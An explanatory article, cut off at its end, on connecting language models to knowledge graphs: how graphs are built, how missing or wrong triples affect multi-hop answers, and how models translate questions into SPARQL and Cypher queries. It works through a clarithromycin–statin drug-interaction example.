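# Knowledge graphs as external memory for language models: multi-hop reasoning and hallucination in technical domains

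## What knowledge graphs, multi-hop questions and hallucinations are

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts stored as typed links between named things, such as the link "capital of" between Santiago and Chile. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The facts it has learned are stored in its weights, which are numbers set during training. A model can also use facts stored outside its weights, for example in a knowledge graph. People connect language models to knowledge graphs mainly to answer questions that require combining several facts. They also hope to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact although they are false or the supplied evidence does not support them.

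In *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues trace the phrase "knowledge graph" to at least 1972 and its present use to Google's announcement of its own Knowledge Graph in 2012. They say the definition is still contentious. The best-known public examples are Wikidata, which volunteers build, and DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia. Amazon, Bloomberg and many other companies keep private ones.

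### Triples, relation types and ontologies

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The relation type is the label on the link between subject and object, and any number of triples can share it. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a survey, formally defines a graph as (E, R, T), where E is the set of entities, R the set of relation types and T the set of triples. Each triple takes its subject and object from E and its relation from R. The triples form a graph because an entity that appears in more than one of them is a single node.

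Take a small graph about drugs:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| clarithromycin | inhibits | CYP3A4 |
| simvastatin | metabolised by | CYP3A4 |
| simvastatin | is a | statin |
| pravastatin | is a | statin |
| simvastatin | can cause | myopathy |

Clarithromycin is an antibiotic, CYP3A4 is an enzyme that breaks down many medicines, statins lower cholesterol, and myopathy is muscle disease. The interaction these triples describe is real and fairly serious. The FDA, the US drug regulator, lists clarithromycin as a strong CYP3A inhibitor, meaning it raises the body's exposure to sensitive medicines at least fivefold, and lists simvastatin as one of those medicines. *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* puts the rise in simvastatin exposure at about tenfold. The clarithromycin label, as PrescriberPoint reproduces it, rules out taking the two together because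 of the risk of myopathy.

The format does not guarantee that a triple is true, however. W3C, the web's main standards body, publishes the most widely used data model for triples. Its *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) treats an asserted triple as only a claim that the relationship holds. A graph is all of its claims taken together.

An ontology is a formal list of the entity types and relation types that a graph may use, with the rules that govern them. For the drug graph, it might declare four entity types (drug, enzyme, drug class, side effect) and state that "inhibits" runs from a drug to an enzyme. Software that enforces this rule can reject "statin inhibits myopathy" but not "pravastatin metabolised by CYP3A4", which is well formed but false. An ontology is also a convention, so two ontologies can define the same term differently. Hogan and colleagues give the example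 of the Olympics, which are not an event if an ontology requires an event to have exactly one venue and one starting time, but are an event under a looser ontology.

Ontologies and similar rule sets can also supply facts that nobody entered. The drug graph has no "interacts with" relation, but a rule can add one: if drug A inhibits an enzyme that metabolises drug B, then A interacts with B. Without such a rule, the person writing the query or the model reading the triples has to supply that pharmacology.

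### Hops and the example question

A hop is one step along one link, and a multi-hop question needs two or more linked facts. Here is one for the drug graph: which statin interacts with clarithromycin, and through which enzyme? The chain that answers it runs

clarithromycin —inhibits→ CYP3A4 ←metabolised by— simvastatin —is a→ statin

The walk starts at the one drug named in the question and goes to the enzyme, CYP3A4. It then follows a "metabolised by" link backwards, since that link points from a drug to the enzyme, and reaches simvastatin. The last link confirms that simvastatin is a statin rather than another kind of drug metabolised by CYP3A4, so simvastatin is the answer.

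Researchers call a node like CYP3A4 the bridge entity. It does not appear in the question, but it must be found before anything about the second drug can be looked up. The other two triples do not help build the chain. "Pravastatin is a statin" matches the question's wording fairly well but does not lead to the answer, and the myopathy triple explains why the question matters but does not identify the drug.

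### Plain text retrieval and graph retrieval

The usual way to give a model outside facts is plain text retrieval, which uses no graph. A program cuts a set of documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the question into a vector too, picks the handful of passages whose vectors are closest, and puts them in the prompt above the question for the model to use in its answer. This is the common form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues. It works well when a single passage states the answer, as a drug label does for clarithromycin and simvastatin. It works less well when the facts are in separate documents. A page on how the body breaks down simvastatin may never mention clarithromycin, and then it has little in common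 with the question except the word "statin", which also appears on every other page about statins.

Graph retrieval uses a graph to fetch triples, paths, passages or a subgraph (the part of the graph selected as evidence for one question). It relies on links for some of what plain text retrieval does by similarity, so a program can get from clarithromycin to simvastatin through the enzyme even if no text mentions both drugs. Many people call all of this GraphRAG, though the name began with one particular system, whose task is rather different from following a chain like this one. *Position*, a review by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) of what graphs can do for language models, describes that system as using a language model to build the graph from a set of documents, then summarising clusters of related entities to answer broad questions about the whole set.

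### Why facts in the weights are hard to combine

A model that has read enough pharmacology will already have all five triples in its weights in some implicit form. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* that the parameters contain no explicit nodes and links that a program could follow. The cleanest recent measurement of whether a model can still join up facts stored this way comes from *ImplicitHop*, a benchmark that Detkov, Karish and colleagues published in October 2026.

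They built chains of one to six hops from Wikidata, using 30 relations that each have a single value, such as director, founder or birth year. A two-hop question might ask in what year the director of *Jaws* was born. When the model had to recall the facts from memory, they first asked it about each fact in the chain separately and dropped the chain if it missed one. When the facts were in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name so the model couldn't answer from memory, and added sixteen decoy chains with the same relations. They switched off the models' reasoning mode and required an immediate answer.

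The three models in this test (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) composed 100% of two-hop chains when the links were stated in the prompt, but only 37 to 64% when they had to recall the links. With four or more hops, they composed 12% or less from recall, even though they demonstrably knew every link in these chains.

Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't make models reliable on long chains either. Kimi, the best of the three models in that test, scored 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. Scores across the models at six hops ranged from 4 to 29%. They rose to between 36 and 71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that a model could use both the text and its memory.

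In another part of the benchmark, Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes as a bare list of edges. The models named a direct neighbour of a starting node 99 to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two hops away only 9 to 40% of the time, despite the perfect two-hop score on Wikidata chains. A likely reason is branching, though nobody tested it here. In the Wikidata chains each relation leads to one place, while a node in the random graph has about three unlabelled neighbours on average, and the model must also rule out any node it could reach in one hop. If branching is the reason, a short labelled chain is much better evidence to put in a prompt than a large piece of raw graph.

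All of these figures describe models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Detkov and colleagues did not test written-out reasoning, which should help a good deal with short chains. Once a model has written "the enzyme is CYP3A4", it can use that fact as it would one in the prompt, where the models did well. The benchmark therefore shows a weakness in recall without written reasoning and does not establish a limit on what current systems can do.

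The weakness also varies a lot between models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports a similar test of closed commercial models, run in January 2026. Without written reasoning, GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's 60% was achieved with 300 meaningless filler tokens after the question, and without them its two-hop score was 46%. Stronger models have come out since, so the two-hop figure may well be out of date.

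Joining two known facts seems to be hard for a language model partly because the model can work out the bridge entity too late to use it. A model passes its input through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the second hop starts to read the bridge entity in the early-to-middle layers. The second hop often succeeded when Shi inserted the right entity at that point, but failed when Shi inserted it in the late layers. Without this intervention, the models composed about half (51 to 55%) of the two-hop chains built from their own knowledge.

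Models do worse on multi-hop questions that depend on facts added after training. Shi used fine-tuning, which is further training on new text, to teach the models changed facts, and they could repeat 97 to 100% of them. On questions where the changed fact was the bridge, they scored about 30%, often because they still used the old entity for the second hop. This is a reason to update a graph rather than a model, since a triple is easy to replace and the next query finds the new one. It does not settle the choice, because Shi also devised a training method that raised the score to between 62 and 71%.

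Exposure in training may matter as much as timing. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised the two-hop score for those people to as much as 76% on unseen questions. For everyone else it stayed at 1 to 2%, whatever the format of the added text. The models were tiny and the data artificial, and Greenblatt's results suggest that large models do better. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for technical fields, where many entities are rare and few documents discuss them together.

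A correct answer does not prove that a model combined separate facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues warn in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may have seen the first and last entities of a chain in the same training text and learned to associate them directly. For example, many drug labels and articles mention clarithromycin next to simvastatin, so a model can answer the question about clarithromycin with "simvastatin" without using the intermediate step, CYP3A4.

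### False, unfaithful, missing and unstable answers

"Hallucination" covers faults that need different remedies. A factual error is a false statement. An unfaithful answer is one that the supplied evidence does not support, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model has the drug graph in its prompt and replies "pravastatin, through CYP3A4". That answer is false, and the graph does not support it. If the model instead replies "lovastatin, through CYP3A4", the answer is true, since the FDA lists lovastatin as another sensitive CYP3A drug. But lovastatin is not in the graph, so it must have come from the model's weights. A doctor might find the answer useful, but an auditor who needs to trace every claim to a source would have to reject it.

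An answer can also be faithful to the graph but false. The graph has no link between pravastatin and CYP3A4, so the rule about shared enzymes yields nothing, and a model that uses only the graph's evidence may well answer that clarithromycin and pravastatin don't interact. They do interact, by a route that the graph leaves out. The FDA's table lists clarithromycin as an inhibitor of OATP1B1 and OATP1B3, two proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes, and pravastatin as a drug that both proteins carry. According to the review *Personalized statin therapy*, taking the two drugs together raises the likelihood of myopathy.

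Whether that "no" is faithful depends on what a missing triple means. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the graph does not contain or imply is false, so "no" follows from the evidence. Under the open-world assumption, which OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, adopts, a missing triple may be true or false, so "no" goes beyond the evidence. An empty query result looks the same under both assumptions, so the difference is easy to overlook when a model has to put that result into words.

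Under the open-world reading, the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Abstention is not an error, but it leaves the question unanswered. A system that declines every question will never hallucinate, so a hallucination rate means little unless it is reported with the share of questions answered.

Instability is a separate problem. A model might answer "simvastatin" on two runs and "pravastatin" on the next, or give a different answer when someone rewords the question or lists the same triples in another order. Stability is how little the answers vary across repeated runs, rewordings and reorderings. A stable answer can still be wrong, because a model that relies on the incomplete drug graph can answer "no" every time, however the question is worded.

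### Where a graph can act

Wang and colleagues classify the uses of knowledge graphs by when the graph is used. Several are used during training, when developers add triples to the training text or change the model's architecture to accept them. Those methods still store the facts in the model's weights. A graph that serves as external memory is used later, when someone asks a question.

Before the model answers, a program can query the graph. In a query, words with a question mark stand for unknowns:

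```
clarithromycin   inhibits         ?enzyme
?drug            metabolised by   ?enzyme
?drug            is a             statin
```

Only one pair of values fits all three lines, ?drug = simvastatin and ?enzyme = CYP3A4, and the database finds it without the model having to combine the facts. A program can also search the graph, starting at clarithromycin and following links outward until it has collected a promising subgraph. Search requires less precision than a query but may return a lot of irrelevant material. With either method, the model may still ignore the retrieved evidence and answer from its weights.

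The graph can constrain the model's output as it is being written. Constrained decoding blocks every next token that would take the output outside a permitted set. If that set is the triples in the drug graph and the model has written "simvastatin metabolised by", it can only write "CYP3A4" next. This guarantees that the triple is in the graph, but not that it is true or relevant to the question.

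A program can use the graph to check an answer after the model has written it. The program breaks the answer into claims, turns each claim into a triple and looks it up in the graph. Some of the systems that Wang and colleagues describe then send the failed claims back to the model for revision. Checked against the drug graph, "Pravastatin, through CYP3A4" would correctly fail. "Lovastatin, through CYP3A4" would also fail even though it is true, so a model told to revise it would give up a correct answer.

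## Building the graph, and what its gaps and errors cost

The links in a knowledge graph usually come either from experts, who enter them by hand, or from a language model that extracts them from documents.

Expert curation is slow. Manda (2025) reports in *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* that the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, took years of drafting, consensus-building and peer review, and argues that biomedical knowledge now grows faster than curators can record it. A language model can read far more text than curators can, but it may invent facts that the text does not support, switch between names for the same relation, or extract different triples each time it runs (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026, *TRIAGE*). Putting examples in the prompt improves the format of the output, but the model then tends to extract too many relations like those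 in the examples and miss others.

Some projects have a model write a first draft for experts to check. DRAGON-AI, one of the systems Manda reviews, searches the literature and existing ontologies, then proposes terms, definitions and links for a curator to accept or reject. In tests on ten ontologies, its hierarchical links (such as "a statin is a drug") were highly precise. Experts found its definitions acceptable but slightly worse than human ones, and only specialists spotted the subtler mistakes. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*, also want people to check the triples that models extract, especially in fields like precision medicine, but concede that reviewing whole graphs by hand currently takes too much labour to scale.

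### From a passage to triples

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues describe a typical extraction pipeline. Here is a short passage to run through it:

> Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4. Simvastatin, a statin metabolised by cytochrome P450 3A4, can cause myopathy. Pravastatin is also a statin, but CYP3A4 does not significantly metabolise it.

The program first splits the document into sections, paragraphs and sentences. Extracting from one sentence at a time makes each triple easy to trace, but a sentence that begins "It also inhibits" can't yield a usable triple until the program identifies what "it" refers to.

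A language model then finds the entities in each sentence and names the relations between them. Its instructions are to output only subject, relation and object, to break a sentence with several claims into several triples, and to keep negations and words like "may" in the relation. Suppose that it follows all of these except the last, and drops "not significantly" from the third sentence:

| Sentence | Subject | Relation | Object |
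|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clarithromycin | inhibits | CYP3A4 |
| 2 | simvastatin | is a | statin |
| 2 | simvastatin | metabolised by | cytochrome P450 3A4 |
| 2 | simvastatin | can cause | myopathy |
| 3 | pravastatin | is a | statin |
| 3 | pravastatin | metabolised by | CYP3A4 |

The next step is merging duplicates. "CYP3A4" and "cytochrome P450 3A4" are two names for one enzyme, so they should be one node. If an ontology lists both names, the program can look them up. Otherwise it has to compare spellings or vectors. If it misses the match, the links from simvastatin and clarithromycin end at different nodes.

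The example query for a statin metabolised by an enzyme that clarithromycin inhibits now returns only pravastatin, through CYP3A4, which is the wrong statin. With only the wrong relation, the query would have returned both statins, and with only the merging error it would have returned nothing.

A looser matching rule would catch this pair of names but might also merge CYP3A4 with CYP3A5, which is a different enzyme. Some merging is still necessary. *Less is More* (2025) proves that if a program merges no entities, graph retrieval degrades into plain text retrieval, provided that the two systems otherwise use the retrieved material in the same way. No path then connects the triples from one passage to those from another.

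If there is an ontology, the program also checks each triple against its list of relations and its rules. The false triple passes because it is well formed. A triple that kept the negation could fail this check, because "not significantly metabolised by" is probably not on the list. A strict check would reject the triple, and a program that replaces unlisted relations with the nearest listed one could turn it into the false one.

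Finally, the program stores the document, section, paragraph and sentence each triple came from. A second model can then compare the triple with its sentence, which would probably catch the missing "not". *Less is More* uses a weaker filter, in which a model scores each triple for reliability without seeing the sentence, so the scores depend on the model's prior knowledge. The record should also include the date, because a graph can keep the main relation and still lose the time or place at which it held. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) introduces this fault on purpose to test retrieval.

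### Whether to extract relations at all

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LinearRAG* that errors like the dropped "not" are a reason to stop extracting relations. In their own example, a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity becomes a triple stating that he did. They also think extraction is unnecessary, since a model can read the relation in the original sentence.

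Some of the evidence comes from medical questions based on US cancer-treatment guidelines. Plain text retrieval scored 62.87% for context relevance, which measures how well the retrieved text matches the question. Graph methods such as LightRAG and HippoRAG scored between 36.86% and 54.61%. They found somewhat more of the evidence needed for an answer but also retrieved a lot of material with little relevance to the question.

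LinearRAG drops the relations and links each entity to the sentences and passages that mention it. An ordinary name-recognition program finds the entities, so building the graph takes no calls to a large language model. For the drug question, LinearRAG would start at clarithromycin, look for sentences that mention it and resemble the question, and move on to the other entities in those sentences, such as CYP3A4. After a few rounds, it would rank the passages and give the top five to the model.

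On the medical questions, Zhuang and colleagues report these scores for LinearRAG and for plain text retrieval, where recall is the share of the necessary evidence that each method found:

| Type of question | Relevance, plain (%) | Relevance, LinearRAG (%) | Recall, plain (%) | Recall, LinearRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 63.71 | 86.09 | 86.24 | 88.86 |
| Complex reasoning | 84.11 | 81.58 | 84.97 | 87.03 |
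| Summarising | 89.94 | 87.89 | 84.14 | 89.13 |
| Creative writing | 58.73 | 72.74 | 44.88 | 89.08 |

LinearRAG is clearly ahead on two kinds of question and about level with plain retrieval on the other two. Its lead in final answers is smaller. When GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the answers, 63.72% were correct with LinearRAG, compared with 61.68% for plain retrieval and 60.77% for the best other graph method.

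LinearRAG, whose graph has no relations, can beat several systems whose graphs have them. Relations may not be what held those systems back, because LinearRAG also searches its graph differently. Zhuang and colleagues tested removing each of its two search stages, but not adding relations. *Don't Worry About Quality* provides some evidence that a system can work with imperfect triples. Its system, CS-RAG, reranks triples by their context. With graphs from three different builders, CS-RAG's exact-match score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, stayed between 52.7% and 54.3%.

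Dropping relations also loses information. A LinearRAG graph links pravastatin to CYP3A4 through the third sentence of the passage just as firmly as it links simvastatin to the enzyme through the second. A model can tell the difference by reading both sentences, but a database can't, so a query for every statin that clarithromycin affects through an enzyme requires links marked "metabolised by". The type of relation can even reverse the conclusion. Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and raises simvastatin levels, while the antibiotic rifampicin increases the enzyme's activity and lowers them. Wu and colleagues therefore insist that programs reasoning over biomedical graphs respect the meaning of each relation, such as "part of" or "regulates".

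LinearRAG makes a good case for dropping relations when the aim is to find passages for a model to read, but exact queries and rules still need those relations.

### The arithmetic of missing links

Coverage is the share of the needed entities or facts that a graph contains. If each link a question needs is present with probability p, independently of the others, then a two-hop chain is complete with probability p × p, because it needs both links. A chain of k hops is complete with probability p^k.

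| Coverage of single links | 2-hop chains intact | 3-hop chains intact | 4-hop chains intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

A graph that has 90% of the links is missing more than a quarter of the three-hop chains. It would need nearly 97% of the links to have 90% of those chains.

In real graphs, gaps cluster around obscure entities, and a single unmerged name can break several chains at once, so gaps are not independent. Suppose that half of a field has every link, the other half has 80% of them, and each chain stays within one half. Average coverage is still 90%, and 76% of three-hop chains survive, slightly more than the formula predicts. But in the sparse half, only 51% survive. Someone who mostly asks about rare diseases or new drugs would find the graph much worse than its average coverage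 suggests.

The formula also assumes that only one chain leads to the answer. If two separate three-hop chains lead there and coverage is 90%, at least one remains intact about 93% of the time. The second chain helps only if the system finds and uses it.

### Experiments that delete triples

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues deleted triples at random from Freebase, a large public graph, and tested three systems on questions from two standard sets, WebQSP and the harder CWQ (*Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, 2025). The most accurate system, RoG, uses a fine-tuned model to propose paths, then looks them up in the graph.

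| Condition | RoG accuracy on WebQSP (%) | RoG accuracy on CWQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 76.75 | 57.49 |
| 20% of triples deleted at random | 72.15 | 53.23 |
| One link cut on a shortest path to an answer | 65.43 | 52.95 |
| No graph | 50.46 | 35.40 |

Randomly deleting links did less harm than the formula might suggest, and the model's memory could explain much of this. If every WebQSP question depended on one link, RoG would score 76.75% on questions whose link survived and 50.46% on the rest. With a fifth of the links deleted, that averages to 71.5%, close to the actual score of 72.15%. The result shows that an incomplete graph can still be much better than none.

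Deleting a triple on a shortest path did more damage, even though other paths often remained. After Zhou and colleagues deleted the triple giving Justin Bieber's nationality as Canadian, all three systems failed to name the country of his birth. The graph still recorded that he was born in London and that this London is in Canada. RoG answered "London", and another system, G-Retriever, answered "Ontario".

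Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the deletions in these experiments may have made questions impossible to answer from the remaining triples. Their later paper, *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025), fixes this by deleting a triple only if other triples still imply it. A program first searches the graph for rules, for example that a child of your parent is your sibling. The researchers then delete a sibling triple, leave the parent and child triples in place, and ask about the sibling. They also replace all names with random numbers, so that a model can't answer from memory.

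Many of the questions have several correct answers, and the researchers track whether a system still finds the one whose triple they deleted, which they call the hard answer. On a graph of family relationships, a system called Generate-on-Graph (GoG) found at least one correct answer to 60% of questions with the full graph and 58% after the deletions, but the share of those successes that included the hard answer fell from 96% to 28%. In most of the remaining successes, GoG found only other correct answers, such as a person's other brothers. On a graph drawn from Freebase, GoG's rate of finding any correct answer fell from 46% to 20%.

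The six other systems they tested also gave the hard answer less often. Systems trained on the incomplete graph held up better than those that only prompted a model. In about 70% of failures, the system never retrieved a path that supported the answer, and in the rest it retrieved one but still answered wrongly. When the researchers supplied both the path and the rule, GPT-3.5 got 84 to 88% of the answers and GPT-4o got 90 to 94%, so the main difficulty was finding the other path. Most of the systems ran on Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, and newer models might search better.

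Some "implied" answers also don't necessarily follow. The researchers accepted a rule if its conclusion appeared in the graph in at least 30% of the cases where its conditions held. One rule infers the currency of the budget of the film *Annie Hall* from the currency used to report New York's economic output. That is a sensible guess, but a cautious system could reasonably decline to make it.

The location of missing links matters as much as their number. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 13 systems on 1,050 questions, each with a small supporting graph, and deleted up to 30% of the graph's links in different ways. They scored answers by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong answers. Deleting links at or near the answer lowered every system's score by between 10.3 and 21.3 points. Deleting links that touched the entity in the question, but not the answer, lowered scores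 by at most 4.2 points, and some systems improved, one by 24.1 points.

For the drug question, the link from clarithromycin to CYP3A4 is one of the links that touch the question's entity but not the answer. Removing it breaks the chain just as removing simvastatin's link to the enzyme would. But simvastatin would still be in the prompt, and the model could pick it as the most likely answer. If that happened in these tests, some of the apparent robustness comes from guessing well among the remaining names. The language models in the study were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

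For the four language models that simply read the triples in a prompt, deleting links near the answer also lowered scores more when the supporting graph was small, by an average of 26.7 points compared with 7.4 when it was large. The larger graphs may have had more alternative paths to the answer.

### Recovering, guessing or declining

When a link is missing, a system can look for another path, guess from memory or abstain. The systems in these experiments often guessed from memory. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, scores rose markedly when entities had their real names instead of numbers, although the graph was otherwise the same.

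GoG is designed to guess when it reaches a gap in the graph. Its model writes the missing triple from memory and continues. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) compared these invented triples with the ones they had deleted. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B and deletion set at 40%, 2.6% of the invented triples matched on CWQ and 13.5% on WebQSP. The test counts a true fact as a miss if its relation is worded differently, but the figures are still very low.

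GoG nevertheless answered 39.33% of the CWQ questions correctly, compared with 13% for the same model with no retrieval. Only 3.4% of its correct answers depended on an invented triple that had no support in the text collection. Another 66.1% were reachable through true links still available to it. The remaining 30.5% came straight from the model, with no path in the graph leading to them, so a correct answer from a graph system is weak evidence that the graph supplied it.

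Kang and colleagues also built TGComplete, a more cautious system that adds a missing link only if it finds a Wikipedia passage to support it. The links it added were more often right (15.2% on CWQ and 21.4% on WebQSP). Its answers were about as accurate as GoG's, at 38.33% on CWQ and 68.33% on WebQSP, where GoG scored 64%. With 300 questions in each set, the comparison could have missed a difference of several points.

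TGComplete also rejected correct links, which made up between 24% and 50% of its rejections. Between 76% and 96% of the correct links that the two systems proposed had no single supporting passage in a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles. Combining several passages or searching a larger collection might find support for more of them. For now, a link that fails the text check can't be traced to a source. That is a good reason to keep it out of an audited system, but only weak evidence that it is false.

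TGComplete may still answer a question when it abstains from adding links. None of these experiments shows how well systems abstain from answering, because their main scores give a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer. Tuning a system to these scores therefore encourages guessing, although in medicine declining to answer would often be better.

Other systems do more to compensate for gaps in the graph. Graph-RFT, from *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025), searches the web more often as the graph gets less complete, and beat GoG at every level of completeness tested. *GR-Agent* gives a model tools for exploring the graph and a memory for promising paths, and does better than other systems that need no training. INSES, the system in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, jumps between entities with similar vectors when no link joins them. This can connect two names for the same entity that were never merged,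 but it could also lead from simvastatin to pravastatin, a different drug.

### Keeping a graph current

A graph can also be wrong because the world has changed. Kang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that need recent facts, some from 2025. GoG scored 13.5% and TGComplete 14.5%, far below their scores after random deletion. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the model's own memory is a poor substitute for facts newer than the model.

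Curated graphs fall out of date because experts update them slowly. A program can rebuild an extracted graph whenever new documents arrive, but if it reads an old drug label and a new one, it may store conflicting claims from the two. Unless the graph records dates, users can't tell which claim is current. Wu and colleagues recommend tools that compare successive versions of a graph and alert curators when a term's meaning has changed. They also recommend automatic checks at every update, similar to the tests software companies run on each code change.

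TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose a set of measures for such checks. Most need no answer key, so a team can use them on a live system. Here are five of them, applied to the six triples from the drug passage:

| Measure | Calculation | Result for the drug passage |
|---|---|---|
| Triple confidence | Geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the triple | Could be high even for the false triple |
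| Extraction consistency | Triples that two runs share, divided by all distinct triples from both, averaged over pairs of runs | 5/7, or 71%, if a second run keeps the "not" |
| Cross-source corroboration | Share of triples that come from at least two documents | 0%, since there is only one document |
| Schema compliance | Share of triples that pass the ontology check | 100%, including the false triple |
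| Entailment ratio | Average probability, according to a separate model, that the source sentence supports the triple | Lower, because the third sentence contradicts its triple |

The merging error needs a different check. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the director of *Inception* also made *Interstellar*. Both films are in the graph, but one is linked to "Christopher Nolan" and the other to "Chris Nolan", so no path connects them. A program can detect the missing path before the model answers and report that the evidence is incomplete. This check would miss the error in the drug graph, because the false triple about pravastatin creates a path from clarithromycin to "statin".

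TRIAGE is a framework that so far has only a small proof of concept and has not been fully validated. Nobody yet knows how low these scores can go before answers get worse. High scores would not rule out tampering, since anyone who can plant false text in the source documents can put false triples into the graph, each with a sentence that supports it.

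## Translating a question into a database query

A knowledge graph, even a complete one, is useful only if the system can find the right triples in it. One way is for the language model to translate the question into a formal query, which a database then runs to find the answer. This works only if the model translates the question correctly.

### The steps

Most systems write queries in SPARQL, for graphs stored as RDF triples, or in Cypher, for graph databases such as Neo4j. The steps for translating a question are much the same for both.

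Entity linking comes first because a query needs the graph's own identifier for each thing in the question. A user may type "Biaxin", a brand name, when the graph has only "clarithromycin". Wikidata identifies everything by a code, and a model that guesses a code from memory may write a valid query about the wrong thing. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkQ, a system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that makes the model look codes up. LinkQ intercepts each request for data, searches the graph for similar names and gives the model the real identifiers.

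The model also needs information about which relations exist and which direction each one runs. LinkQ's opening prompt describes the graph's data and schema, and developers have to update the prompt when they switch to another graph, according to *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025).

A description of the graph helps some models more than others. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested seven models on UniProt, a public protein database, and let them query it before they answered. Gemma-4-31B got 15.7% of questions right with no ontology in the prompt, 44.4% with UniProt's own ontology, and 52.7% with a summary of the types and relations that occur in the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 95.2% and 96.0% in all three conditions, perhaps because it could work out the graph's structure by querying.

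The model then writes the query, the database runs it, and the model turns the result into a sentence. Fact Finder, a medical system that uses Cypher, works this way. On 69 test samples, it retrieved the correct nodes with 78% precision (Steinigen, Teucher and colleagues, 2026), so roughly a fifth of what it retrieved was wrong. The model can also introduce errors when it writes the final sentence, by adding something that the database never returned. LinkQ shows the table of results next to the model's summary, so a user can compare them.

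### The example query, line by line

Here is the question about clarithromycin and statins in SPARQL:

```
PREFIX : <http://example.org/drugs/>

SELECT ?drug ?enzyme
WHERE {
  :clarithromycin  :inhibits       ?enzyme .   # line 1
  ?drug            :metabolisedBy  ?enzyme .   # line 2
  ?drug            :isA            :statin .   # line 3
}
```

SELECT lists the unknowns to return. The database looks for values that make all three lines after WHERE match triples in the graph:

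| Line | Matching triple | Values so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 | ?enzyme = CYP3A4 |
| 2 | simvastatin metabolised by CYP3A4 | ?enzyme = CYP3A4, ?drug = simvastatin |
| 3 | simvastatin is a statin | no change |

The result is a table with one row, which contains simvastatin and CYP3A4. The database can take the lines in any order. If it starts with line 3, it finds both simvastatin and pravastatin, and line 2 then eliminates pravastatin. A six-hop question just needs more lines, although a long query can be slow on a large graph.

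Cypher draws the same chain with arrows:

```
MATCH (:Drug {name: "clarithromycin"})-[:INHIBITS]->(enzyme)
      <-[:METABOLISED_BY]-(drug)-[:IS_A]->(:Class {name: "statin"})
RETURN drug.name, enzyme.name
```

### How the query goes wrong

Small changes to the SPARQL query produce most of the typical failures. Suppose that the ontology says "inhibits" and "metabolised by" both run from a drug to an enzyme:

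| Mistake | Result | Does it break the ontology's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 reversed: `?enzyme :metabolisedBy ?drug` | Nothing | Yes, an enzyme can't be the subject |
| Lines 1 and 2 replaced by `:clarithromycin :interactsWith ?drug` | Nothing | Yes, the relation doesn't exist |
| Wrong relation in line 2: `?drug :inhibits ?enzyme` | Nothing | No |
| Line 2 left out | simvastatin, CYP3A4; pravastatin, CYP3A4 | No |
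| Line 1 left out | simvastatin, CYP3A4 | No |

All five queries are valid SPARQL, so the database runs them without an error. In a neuroscience test on five graphs, some queries also parsed but were incorrect.

The last two mistakes are the hardest to notice. Without line 2, nothing connects the enzyme to the statins, so the database pairs CYP3A4 with every statin in the graph. The model would then output the false claim that clarithromycin interacts with pravastatin through CYP3A4. Without line 1, the query finds statins and the enzymes that metabolise them, whether or not clarithromycin affects those enzymes. This query happens to return the right answer from this tiny graph, but in a fuller graph it would also return fluvastatin, which the body metabolises mainly through a different enzyme, CYP2C9.

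### What LinkQ gains from looking things up

Li and colleagues tested LinkQ on 120 questions about Wikidata, 24 for each of five types. They compared LinkQ running on GPT-4 with GPT-4 writing Wikidata queries on its own.

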